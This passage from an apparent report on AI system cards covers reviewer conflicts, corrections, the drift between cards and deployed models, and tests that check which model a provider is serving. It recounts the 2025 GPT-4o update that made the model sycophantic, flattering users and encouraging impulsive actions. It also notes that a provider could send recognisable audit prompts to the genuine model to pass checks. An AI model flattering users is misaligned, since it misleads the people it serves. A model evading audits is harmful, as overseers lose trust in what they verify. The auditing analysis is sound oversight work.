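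Shared blind spots are a more serious concern. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* argues that graders from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic's experience supports using outside checks. In the Mythos 5.1 card, it stated that it had run most of the evaluations itself, but that outside evaluators had caught the recent incidents its internal evaluations missed. Outsiders can't always repeat the work, though. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline results depend on internal test software or settings that aren't public, which it says is common across the industry.

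Employees who write about their company's product also have a conflict of interest. They may want the launch to go ahead, and their bonuses or shares may depend on it. Earlier studies that Peters and Chin-Yee cite found that scientists and science reporters often exaggerate findings too. So replacing a model with an employee does not make a review independent.

But the two conflicts have different remedies. A company can protect an employee from the product team and hold them responsible for a false statement. It can't hold a model responsible, but it can measure the model's bias by planting known errors in a draft and counting how many the model finds. It can also use another developer's model, which is less likely to share the same blind spots. The best arrangement is probably to have a different developer's model check every claim and a person outside the product team check the disputed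 claims, the main safety conclusions and the list of omissions. The card should name the models that graded the tests, drafted the text and reviewed it.

### Who signs

In Anthropic's process for Opus 4.6, as Mowshowitz describes it, one team evaluates the model and a separate stress-testing team critiques the evaluation. The report then goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, and the chief executive makes the final decision.

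Anthropic (2025) went further in its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and published the reviews by its stress-testing team and by METR along with the report. The front page gives an evidence cut-off of 20 August and a completion date of 26 October, so readers can tell that the report does not cover anything Anthropic learned in the 67 days between them. That much time would be hard to find before a commercial launch, but a card can give both dates however short the gap.

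A single signature under a long card means little, because nobody can vouch for all of it. For Model M, the invented release, the developer could divide the responsibility like this:

| Signer | What the signer confirms |
|---|---|
| Head of evaluation | The list of runs is complete up to the cut-off, and the card's numbers match the records |
| Head of red-teaming | The card covers every unsolved finding, at least in general terms |
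| Product owner | The snapshot and configuration in the card are the ones going on sale |
| Reviewer outside the product team | All five steps are complete, with any unresolved objections attached |
| Responsible executive | The executive has read the objections and accepts the remaining risk |

None of them confirms that Model M is safe, because no record could support that. The digital signature that a build process can add to the card shows only that nobody has altered the file since the company signed it, so an inaccurate card can have a valid signature.

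### Marking corrections

A correction should give the date, the place in the card, the old text, the new text and the reason. The Sonnet 4.6 changelog does this for the BrowseComp scores and adds that Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent setup. The entry about Eleos in the Mythos Preview card is less useful because it doesn't state which findings changed, so a reader would have to compare the two versions.

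Even a one-word change can narrow a commitment. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic changed a commitment covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to one covering "all future frontier models", which includes fewer models. Anthropic explained that the new wording matched the original promise in the Opus 4.5 card. Readers can judge that explanation only because the changelog shows both versions.

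If someone later found four more harmful answers in Model M's test, the invented entry might read:

> The result for harmful requests changed from "12 of 1,000 (1.2%, interval 0.7% to 2.1%)" to "16 of 1,000 (1.6%, interval 1.0% to 2.6%)" because the grading model had missed four harmful answers. The system has not changed.

Developers also edit cards when the system changes. The changelog in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* includes such edits. Anthropic had changed a safeguard on AI development work so that it switched to an Opus model, then rewrote its description of the safeguard and deleted a footnote about the earlier version. The old text was not necessarily wrong when Anthropic published it. A customer who used Fable 5 before the change would need the earlier card to find out which safeguards applied at the time, so developers should keep every version available.

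## How published cards stop matching the deployed system

Suppose the developer of Model M, the invented release, publishes the corrected card, and it is accurate as far as the developer knows. The card can still end up wrong in three ways. The developer can point the product's name to a newer snapshot. It can keep the snapshot but change something around it, such as the output filter or the default reasoning effort. Or it can change nothing and discover that a published result was wrong.

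Documentation drift is the growing mismatch between a published card and the deployed system. How much of the card goes out of date depends on the cause. New weights put every score in doubt, while a new filter mostly affects results measured with filtering on. A corrected result affects only the statements based on it, but a correction to a widely used test can make many companies' cards out of date at once.

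### New weights under an old name

DeepSeek sold API access to its general chat model under the name deepseek-chat. The company's *Change Log* (2026) lists ten models served under that name over about nineteen months.

| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat | Change that DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Instruction following (IFEval): 63.9% to 77.6% |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Mathematics (MATH): 55.0% to 71.0% |
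| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | Win rate on ArenaHard: 68.3% to 76.3% |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Mathematics (MATH-500): 74.8% to 82.8% |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | No scores in the log |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Competition mathematics (AIME): 39.6 to 59.4 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | New scores, with no earlier ones for comparison |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English |
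| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | No scores in the log |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | No scores in the log |

An application that called deepseek-chat throughout this period needed no code changes, and its owner might not have noticed any of the switches, two of which came a week apart. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name to another model, V4-Flash with thinking mode off, and announced that it would retire the name in July.

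A silent update changes a system's behaviour without the provider publicly tying the change to a version and a date. DeepSeek gave both every time, so these updates were not silent, but a card that named only deepseek-chat still went out of date. The log was little help to anyone who had relied on the card for safety information, because none of its ten entries reports how often the new model refused harmful requests or gave harmful answers. A customer who had tested the June 2024 model for harmful answers would have had to repeat the test to learn whether the result still held in September.

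The model behind a name can also change when the name includes a version number. DeepSeek introduced deepseek-v4-flash in April 2026 and began serving a retrained model under the same name on 31 July. On 10 September it retired V4 Flash and temporarily sent requests for that name to V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture and can process images. A card written for the April model would not cover how the system handles harmful images. The July update also applied only to the API, so for a time DeepSeek ran different models in its API and its own app.

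OpenAI likewise retrained GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in the model's first year, each with new training. The update of 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

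Before release, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test, and the company went ahead. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle". It wrote system cards for big launches, so an update of this size would not normally have had one.

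To fix the problem, OpenAI first changed the system prompt, late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about a day. In less than a week, ChatGPT had run the old model, the new one, the new one with a different prompt and then the old one again, all under the name GPT-4o.

### Changes around the weights

Developers can greatly change a system's behaviour without retraining the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 about Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to three such changes.

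| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| A fault in clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| A system prompt line limiting the length of its text | 16 to 20 April | One evaluation fell by 3% |

All three affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API. A model card score measured through the API at high effort therefore remained accurate for API customers, but for most of March it did not describe Claude Code's default setting.

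If Anthropic had regenerated a card from a configuration record like Model M's, the card would have shown the new effort setting and the new prompt but not the fault, because a configuration record lists only what the developer intended. The software was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. Instead, it deleted old reasoning on every later turn, so the agent no longer had its reasons for earlier edits. Code reviews and automated tests also missed the fault, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

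Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes similar faults in the servers that run its models. In August 2025 the company began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations, which made the answers worse. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour 16% were affected.

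Another fault came from a mismatch in numerical precision. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one of the likelier ones. Anthropic's models calculated these probabilities in 16 bits, but on Google's chips the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, ran some steps in 32 bits to save time. Different steps could then give different results for which token was likeliest, and the software sometimes left the likeliest one out of the choice.

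Anthropic had installed a workaround in December 2024 and removed it in late August 2025 because it believed it had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a fault in the software's shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes made the shortcut return completely wrong results. Model M's configuration record lists precision only as "16-bit", and an entry like that would have been the same before, during and after the fault.

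Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline users reported, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. So even a developer that reran its tests and regenerated its card every week might have published the same scores again.

### Revised evidence

The evidence about a deployed system can also change while the system stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) note in *Silent Updates* that xAI's card for Grok 4.1 corrects an error in the company's earlier reporting. Someone who still relies on the older document can easily miss a correction in a newer card. Anthropic made its BrowseComp correction easier to follow by putting it in the original card.

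Outside organisations also revise the evidence that cards quote. In 2026 METR corrected its time horizons, and the research group Epoch AI issued a corrected version of the FrontierMath set of difficult mathematics problems. The same year, OpenAI withdrew its support for the coding test SWE-bench Verified. The models did not change, but cards that quote the earlier figures now need a note. DeepSeek's log still lists a SWE-bench Verified score of 66.0 for V3.1, from August 2025, without a comment. None of the log's 2026 entries uses the test.

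A test can also change while its name stays nearly the same. Terminal-Bench measures how well agents work at a computer's command line. On 10 September 2026 DeepSeek reported three scores for V4.1 Flash:

- 90.6 on version 2.1
- 30.0 on version 3.0
- 31.2 on version 4.0

For the updated model in October it reported only the version 4.0 score, which was 42.3. That was 11 points higher than the September model's score on version 4.0, although the harness may explain part of the difference, since the log gives the harness only for the October run. A card that listed 90.6 for the September model and 42.3 for the October one, both under "Terminal-Bench", would suggest that the model had become far worse.

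Evidence links make these problems easier to fix, because a program can use them to find every sentence in every card that relies on the old result. Without them, someone has to remember which cards quoted that result.

### What outsiders can verify

Developers can compare a card with their own records, but customers and auditors have only what the company publishes. Abraham and Bucknall scored how much is published by nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and by seven hosts, services such as Amazon's Bedrock and Together AI that run models from several developers.

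The scorecard for the nine providers has 29 questions in seven groups: version names, change notes, whether the chatbot and the API run the same model, how the company retires old models, whether safety tests are linked to deployed versions, how far users can reproduce an answer, and whether outsiders can monitor the service. Yes-or-no questions are worth up to one point, and questions answered with a number, such as the days of notice before a model's retirement, are worth up to three. The maximum is 37 points, or 35 for Cohere and AI21, which have no comparable chatbot.

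One person did all the scoring and backed each score with a source, an access date and a quoted passage, for a total of more than 270 entries. Where a company had changed its documents, the rater used archived copies from up to a year earlier. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score and whether the rater had treated similar evidence alike. When all nine companies scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples.

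The average was 16.4 points, or 44.4% of the maximum. OpenAI scored highest (23) and Meta lowest (8). The individual questions are more informative than the totals.

| What the provider publishes or allows | Providers |
|---|---|
| API names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| A name that it documents as always meaning the same snapshot | 5 of 9 |
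| Outside benchmarking, under its terms of service | 3 of 9 |
| Notes on how an existing model's behaviour has changed | 3 of 9 (see below) |
| Notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshot that each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to tie an API answer to the evaluation of the model that gave it | 0 of 9 |
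| A usage policy tied to a specific version | 0 of 9 |

For notes on changed behaviour, the paper's text gives four of nine providers, but the score printed beside it is three. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main result, and the researchers' published evidence tables may show the correct number.

Companies test their models and publish the results, but outsiders can't connect those results to the system they are using. For example, OpenAI published a 40-page card for GPT-5 with detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers using the API can choose a dated snapshot such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI does not state in the card which dated snapshot produced the scores.

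Anthropic is the only company that names the snapshot it tested, and Abraham and Bucknall rate it as only partly meeting this criterion. The Opus 4.7 card states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest result is a cautious way to estimate danger, but it means those figures don't describe the released model.

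Even when a company names the snapshot, customers have to rely on the company's word. The API returns whatever model name the provider has set, and customers have no public way to check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind that name are the ones the company tested. Chatbots are even harder to check, because none of the seven providers that run one discloses which snapshot it uses, and only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its notes for developers.

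The form of a model's name can mislead readers about whether it refers to a fixed snapshot. Since the Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic has used undated names for fixed snapshots, whereas DeepSeek's versioned name moved from one model to another. *Silent Updates* is inconsistent on this point, giving claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias in one passage and describing that generation's names as fixed in another.

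The scores depend on choices in the rubric. It counts six of the nine providers as restricting outside benchmarking, but only Cohere's terms forbid it explicitly. The other five prohibit using the service to build competing products, a ban they could apply to benchmarking. Counting only explicit bans would raise the number of providers that permit benchmarking from three to eight. The rubric also gives a long notice period up to three times as many points as a link between an API answer and its evaluation. Cohere ranks second by points and first by percentage (62.9% against OpenAI's 62.2%), although its terms prevent outsiders from checking its claims.

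Abraham and Bucknall used only public evidence, so a low score shows a lack of disclosure, not bad internal practice. Meta's API was partly closed to new users during the study, which may have contributed to its low score. The co-author checked the scores but did not score independently. The results describe one period, and many of the documents were accessed in May 2026, before that autumn's releases.

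*AI Transparency Atlas* asserts that companies rarely update their documentation after major updates, but it gives no count and did not measure how often cards become wrong. Its scoring system gives a model's version and version history only 3 points out of 100, so a company could score highly with a card that was a year out of date. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a review of 44 studies by Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), suggests that one reason documents go stale is that tools for monitoring running systems are rarely connected to companies' compliance records.

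### The same model on different hosts

Many customers don't buy a model from its developer, and the developer's card may not describe what their host provides. Abraham and Bucknall document four kinds of difference, in retirement dates (twice), filters and numerical precision:

- Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later.
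- Cohere retired one of its Command R models in September 2025, but Bedrock was due to keep it until August 2026.
- Microsoft's Azure applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default that OpenAI's own API does not have.
- Together AI runs the open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while another host, Groq, does not disclose the precision it uses for the same weights.

The researchers describe these as cases of materially different behaviour, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The two retirement cases show that a model can stay in use after its developer stops supporting it, but they don't show that its answers change. The precision case shows only that customers lack information, because nobody compared the two hosts' answers. The Azure filters are the clearest case of different behaviour, because a system that blocks some requests will have a different refusal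 rate from one that doesn't.

Anthropic's three server faults in 2025 affected its own API more than outside hosts. In the worst hour, the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's API, but it peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect outside hosts. During those weeks, a customer who bought Claude through Google got answers closer to the card than one who bought it from Anthropic, so the developer's own service is not always the safest reference.

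The study's scores for hosts don't reflect most of this. Six of the seven hosts earned three of the four possible points. Together AI was the only one to disclose its precision, yet it has the same score as Groq, which automatically sends requests for some older Llama models to newer ones, according to its release notes. A card for a hosted model needs to name the host, list the settings the host has disclosed, and state which ones it hasn't.

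### Whether companies should disclose every change

Companies that run large services change them constantly. Most of these changes are probably harmless, and a customer who received a notice for each one would soon stop reading them, including the few that mattered. Users also seem to be poor judges of whether a model has changed. Chen, Zhu and Zheng studied more than 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* reports that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pairs of unchanged models. The researchers think that people got used to better answers elsewhere. The votes date from 2023 and 2024, but there is no obvious reason to think the habit has gone away. If users complain about models that haven't changed, publishing every small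 change might only lead them to blame those changes.

This objection is weak because it relies on the company to know which changes are harmless. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle. Anthropic spent weeks testing the line that limited the length of Claude Code's answers and found no decline until it ran a broader set of evaluations. The load-balancing change that sent many requests to the wrong servers was routine. These cases show that a company's expectations are a poor guide to which changes to record. They do not show that companies usually misjudge their changes, because a company writes a postmortem only when something has gone wrong, and nobody outside knows how many changes did no harm.

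Users' complaints were also correct in both of Anthropic's cases, though the company struggled at first to distinguish them from ordinary variation in feedback. With a public, dated list of changes, users could at least have checked whether their problems began when the company changed something. Anthropic did explain the lower default effort in a message inside Claude Code, although most users then kept the new setting.

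The concern about burying readers applies much less to a log than to notices and new cards, because nobody has to read a log from beginning to end. A customer can search it when results shift, and a program can check it daily for changes to the model the customer uses. Only two of the nine providers currently publish change notes that programs can read.

So companies can reasonably decline to issue a new card for every change, but they have little reason not to record every deliberate change publicly. Abraham and Bucknall similarly propose logging each changed component and running a new evaluation only when behaviour shifts beyond a set threshold. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT. But a log can't include faults the company hasn't noticed, such as the one that made Claude Code forget its reasoning. Finding those requires testing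 the running system.

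## Testing whether the served system is the one documented

A customer can test a running system by sending it the same prompts many times and comparing its answers with those of a version they trust. Comparing single answers doesn't work, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Turning the randomness off doesn't help much. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of two open models with the randomness off, in which the researchers sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because the services used different chips and software. A useful test therefore has to measure whether the overall pattern of answers differs by more than chance would explain.

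### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test of this kind. It compares an API with a reference, which could be the weights that the developer published or the same API at an earlier date. The test starts from the assumption that both give every possible answer with the same probability, then looks for evidence against it:

1. Choose the prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 snippets of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
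2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from each system, at temperature 1, and stop each answer after 50 tokens.
3. Compare the answers to each prompt in pairs, and count the positions where both have the same token. This count is the pair's similarity.
4. Calculate the distance between the two systems, called the maximum mean discrepancy: (average similarity within the reference's answers) + (average similarity within the API's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).
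5. Work out how large a distance chance alone would produce. One way is to shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one.

In an invented example, the reference answers a prompt "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, while the API answers "yes" 80% and "no" 20%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and two API answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. One answer from each matches with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The distance is 0.52 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. It would be zero if both systems had the same probabilities.

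In simulations, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against low-precision and watermarked versions of a model. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It also detected a little extra training on computer code more than half the time, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia. This suggests that customers can detect a change without guessing which subject it will affect.

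Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (each one model at one host) for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. To be fair to the hosts, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights. They flagged 11. No single audit cost more than $0.93. Perplexity failed every test, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

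Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that no host saw the results before publication. The code and a large set of answers are public, so others can check the work.

A flagged endpoint is different but not necessarily worse. On a coding benchmark, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores. An endpoint can also pass when it shouldn't. Cai and colleagues found that when a host sent only 20% of requests to a low-precision version, the test flagged the endpoint no more often than it would by chance. For smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the low-precision version.

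Simpler checks did no better. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of full-precision models from that of low-precision ones, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Asking a model its name revealed at most its family, and a system prompt could make it claim a different one. On MMLU, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% in a low-precision version, so a host could switch to the low-precision version with little effect on the benchmark scores a buyer sees.

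### Cheaper tests

Model Equality Testing is affordable to run once, but running it every hour would cost about $146 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that cuts this to $0.14. It relies on the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some APIs return along with the answer. The test sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back and records these log probabilities. They vary slightly between identical requests, so the test averages them over several requests and compares the averages with earlier ones.

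In tests on 290 altered versions of five small open models, the method reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while Model Equality Testing needed half of the weights to be gone. However, only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many hosts, return the probabilities the method uses, and a provider can block the requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out the method's one-token request there.

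Chauvin and colleagues also checked 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They used a strict threshold, requiring a score at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply, so the suspected changes remain unconfirmed.

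Newer tests need only the text of the answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for "border inputs", prompts where two or more tokens tie as the most likely next one. At low temperature a model nearly always picks the most likely token, so a tiny change in the weights can break the tie and visibly change the answers. They report that their method costs 30 times less than existing ones and is about as accurate as the best tests that use probabilities.

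*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for a different customer, who buys access through a reseller that might substitute a cheaper model. The test relies on each model's tendency to choose some answers more often than others, for example when asked to pick a random number. The customer asks five questions 50 times each, and every question asks for a choice from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. The customer then compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official API. A chi-squared test gives a p-value for each question, and a formula combines the five p-values so that one very clear difference counts heavily.

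An audit takes 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, plus up to 96 cents to collect the stored answers. Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four models they studied most closely, more than 99.5% of the test's decisions were correct. But this figure covers 15 substitutes for every honest endpoint, so false alarms barely affect it. A test that caught every substitute but wrongly flagged the honest endpoint 5% of the time would still be right 99.7% of the time.

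Customers who run frequent tests need to allow for false alarms. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a weekly test of an unchanged system would raise about 2.6 false alarms a year, and an hourly test would raise about 438.

A customer can also compare the API with a copy of the model on their own computer, but only if the weights are public. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that draws one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from the local copy, then ranks each API answer among the local ones. If both came from the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly across the prompts.

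### What these tests can't show

None of these tests can identify the cause of a change. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only its settings or instructions. DeepSeek Flash failed the test 99% to 100% of the time even after modest new instructions, such as answering in lowercase. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes, such as a system prompt calling it a helpful assistant, and every time after some changes they classed as large. A customer therefore can't tell from an alarm whether the provider substituted another model or changed the system prompt, and can't rule out either if there is no alarm.

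An alarm over a new system prompt is still useful to someone checking a system card, because the card covers the prompt too. The more serious limit is that the tests don't measure safety. If the developer of the invented Model M loosened its output filter, the answers to questions about letters and colours would stay the same, because those answers never triggered the filter. The tests could also raise an alarm over a change that left the rate of harmful answers at 1.2%.

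Model Equality Testing works with any prompts, so a customer could run it on harmful requests. The test could detect that the answers had changed, but someone would have to grade them to learn whether they had become more harmful, and that amounts to a new safety test. Chauvin and colleagues therefore recommend using their cheap test to decide when to investigate further.

A dishonest provider can also easily spot fixed test prompts, especially a lone "x" every hour, and could send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Varying the prompts makes this harder.

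The choice of reference matters most when the customer buys directly from the developer of a closed model. The official API is then the system under test, so the customer can compare it only with its own earlier answers. Answers collected in October can show whether the system has changed since then, but not whether the October system matched the card. A developer could help by publishing a fingerprint in the card, meaning how many times the tested snapshot gave each answer to a fixed set of questions under the tested configuration. Customers would still rely on the developer to have collected the counts honestly, but an honest developer could learn from customers about mistakes such as a wrong server setting.

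### What a provider can prove

Providers can give stronger evidence because they control the weights and the servers. Their options differ mainly in what the customer still has to take on trust.

| What the provider offers | What it proves | What the customer must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned snapshot | Nothing; it is a promise not to change the model | The provider's word |
| Content hash | Two versions with the same hash are identical | That the server runs the version with that hash |
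| Signed model file | The file is the one that the developer released | That the host uses the file |
| Signed configuration record | The provider committed to this configuration on this date | That the server runs it |
| Test in secure hardware | This model got this result on this test | The hardware maker, and the quality of the test |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A model with fixed weights got this score on a public test | The proof software, and that the same weights are in use |

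The host Replicate goes further than a pinned name by identifying each deployment with a hash of its content. Old versions remain available under their hashes. Abraham and Bucknall call this the strongest such practice they found and write that an evaluator who records the hash can later check that the served version is identical. That doesn't hold for someone who sees only the API, because Replicate supplies the hash and the customer can't recompute it from the answers. But the hash does prevent accidental confusion between versions and takes almost no compute, and supplying a false one would be a specific, provable lie.

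People who download a signed model file can use the developer's public key to check that nobody has altered the weights since the developer signed them. API customers never receive the file, so they have only the host's claim that it is serving the signed weights.

### Hashing the whole configuration

A hash of the weights stays the same when the provider rewrites the system prompt, replaces a classifier or sends some requests to another model. Model M's developer could swap output filter 2.3 for the weaker 2.2, which let 9 of 40 red-team attempts through, without changing the hash of model-m-001.

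A signed configuration record would cover these parts too. The developer would separately hash the weights, the system prompt, the filters with their thresholds, the list of tools and the routing rules. It would put these hashes in the record along with plain settings such as temperature and reasoning effort, then hash the whole record, sign that hash together with the date and return it with every answer. Replacing a filter would change the filter's hash and therefore the record's hash, so customers would see a new value in their next answer. The system card would list the value that applied during the tests.

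The record can be public even if the system prompt is secret, since a hash doesn't reveal the text. Someone could guess a short prompt and confirm the guess by hashing it, so the developer should add a random string before hashing. An auditor who later receives the prompt and the random string can check them against the published hash.

The signature proves who issued the record and when, but not that the server follows it. If a fault made a server ignore a setting, as happened to Anthropic in 2025, the record would not change, so customers would still need to test the answers. The record would take negligible computing, but the developer would have to build it into its release process and decide how to handle gradual rollouts, when different customers have different configurations on the same day.

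### Running the evaluation in secure hardware

Some processors have a sealed-off area, called a trusted execution environment, that encrypts its memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read or alter what runs inside. The chip can also produce an attestation, in this case a statement of exactly which software it has loaded, signed with a key that nobody can extract. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to produce test results that neither the developer nor the auditor can fake:

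1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. The secure environment starts from a public software image, and the chip attests to it.
3. The developer uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted test, so neither sees the other's material.
4. The environment runs the test and signs a statement with the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, together with the result. The statement goes into a public log.
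5. Customers use the model in another secure environment, which checks the model's hash against the log before it accepts any prompts and signs each answer.

The last step would connect an API answer to the evaluation of the model that gave it. None of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard makes this possible. Outsiders also can't repeat Model M's safety test because its requests are private, but the method would let an outside auditor run its own secret requests on the model without holding the weights.

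The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues say it cost 21.7 times as much as ordinary inference on a graphics chip, but their results list $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the secure environment and $0.12 on the graphics chip, a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the ratio for an ordinary processor without the secure environment. The prototype also produced only 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on the graphics chip. If Model M were as small as the prototype's model, Llama 3.1 8B, and used its full limit of 4,000 tokens on each of 1,000 answers, its safety test would cost about $232 but take 25 days on one machine.

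Most of that overhead came from running the model on a general-purpose processor. Cai and colleagues measured a model of the same size on an NVIDIA graphics chip with secure features. The secure mode reduced tokens per second by only 2.9% with 64 requests at once and by 15.4% with a single request. The method therefore seems practical for small models today. The largest models need many chips working together, and in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues reported that the secure mode did not support several at once.

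Memory limits also forced Schnabl and colleagues to reduce the model to 4-bit precision. The 4-bit version scored 51.4% on MMLU, against 58.9% for the 16-bit version on a GPU. They suggest that the environment could also attest that the 4-bit version was made from the 16-bit one, so that a developer could test the former and sell the latter. Because the scores differ by 7.5 points, a card should not present the 4-bit result as the 16-bit version's score.

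*Laminator* (2024) applies the same approach to the card itself. Its software collects attestations about a model, each tied to the chip maker's certificates, into an "assertion bundle". A reader's program checks the bundle and produces a card from the claims that pass. The prototype uses Intel's SGX, an early type of secure environment with little memory, so it would not suit a large language model. But the idea fits well with the evidence links in a generated card, because a reader could check each link without relying on the developer's records.

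In all these designs, the customer trusts the hardware maker instead of the provider. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack secure environments, so an attestation is only as reliable as the chip's latest security fixes. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, which makes a false result less likely but gives attackers more places to steal the weights. An attestation also doesn't fix a poor test, since the chip would sign the wrong total if the grading model missed four harmful answers.

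### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to model evaluations. The developer commits to a fixed set of weights, runs the model on a public dataset and publishes a proof that those weights produced the stated score. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker.

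The obstacle is the time it takes to make the proofs. According to Gao and colleagues, an earlier system needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. Chauvin and colleagues report that zkLLM, a 2024 system for language models, takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights. At five minutes each, proofs for Model M's 1,000 answers would take about 83 hours, even if a single proof could cover a whole answer. Proving the harmful-answer rate would also require proofs for the filters and for the model that graded the answers.

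The method of South and colleagues covers scores on public inputs, so a developer could train the model on the test questions and still produce a valid proof of a high score. The method is therefore poorly suited to red-team prompts and other tests that depend on secrecy. It may already be practical for a small classifier with a public test set, but secure hardware is currently the more realistic option for a commercial language model.

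### Contracts that limit testing

Most providers don't yet offer proofs of this kind, so customers and researchers depend on tests through the API, which the terms of service may forbid. Cohere and the host Together AI ban benchmarking outright. The more common ban on building competing products can also be applied to testing. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and according to press reports cited by Abraham and Bucknall, benchmarking was among its concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic would treat a customer or a university the same way, but the risk may deter a small auditor. Sending harmful requests to check a safety claim also risks breaking acceptable-use rules.

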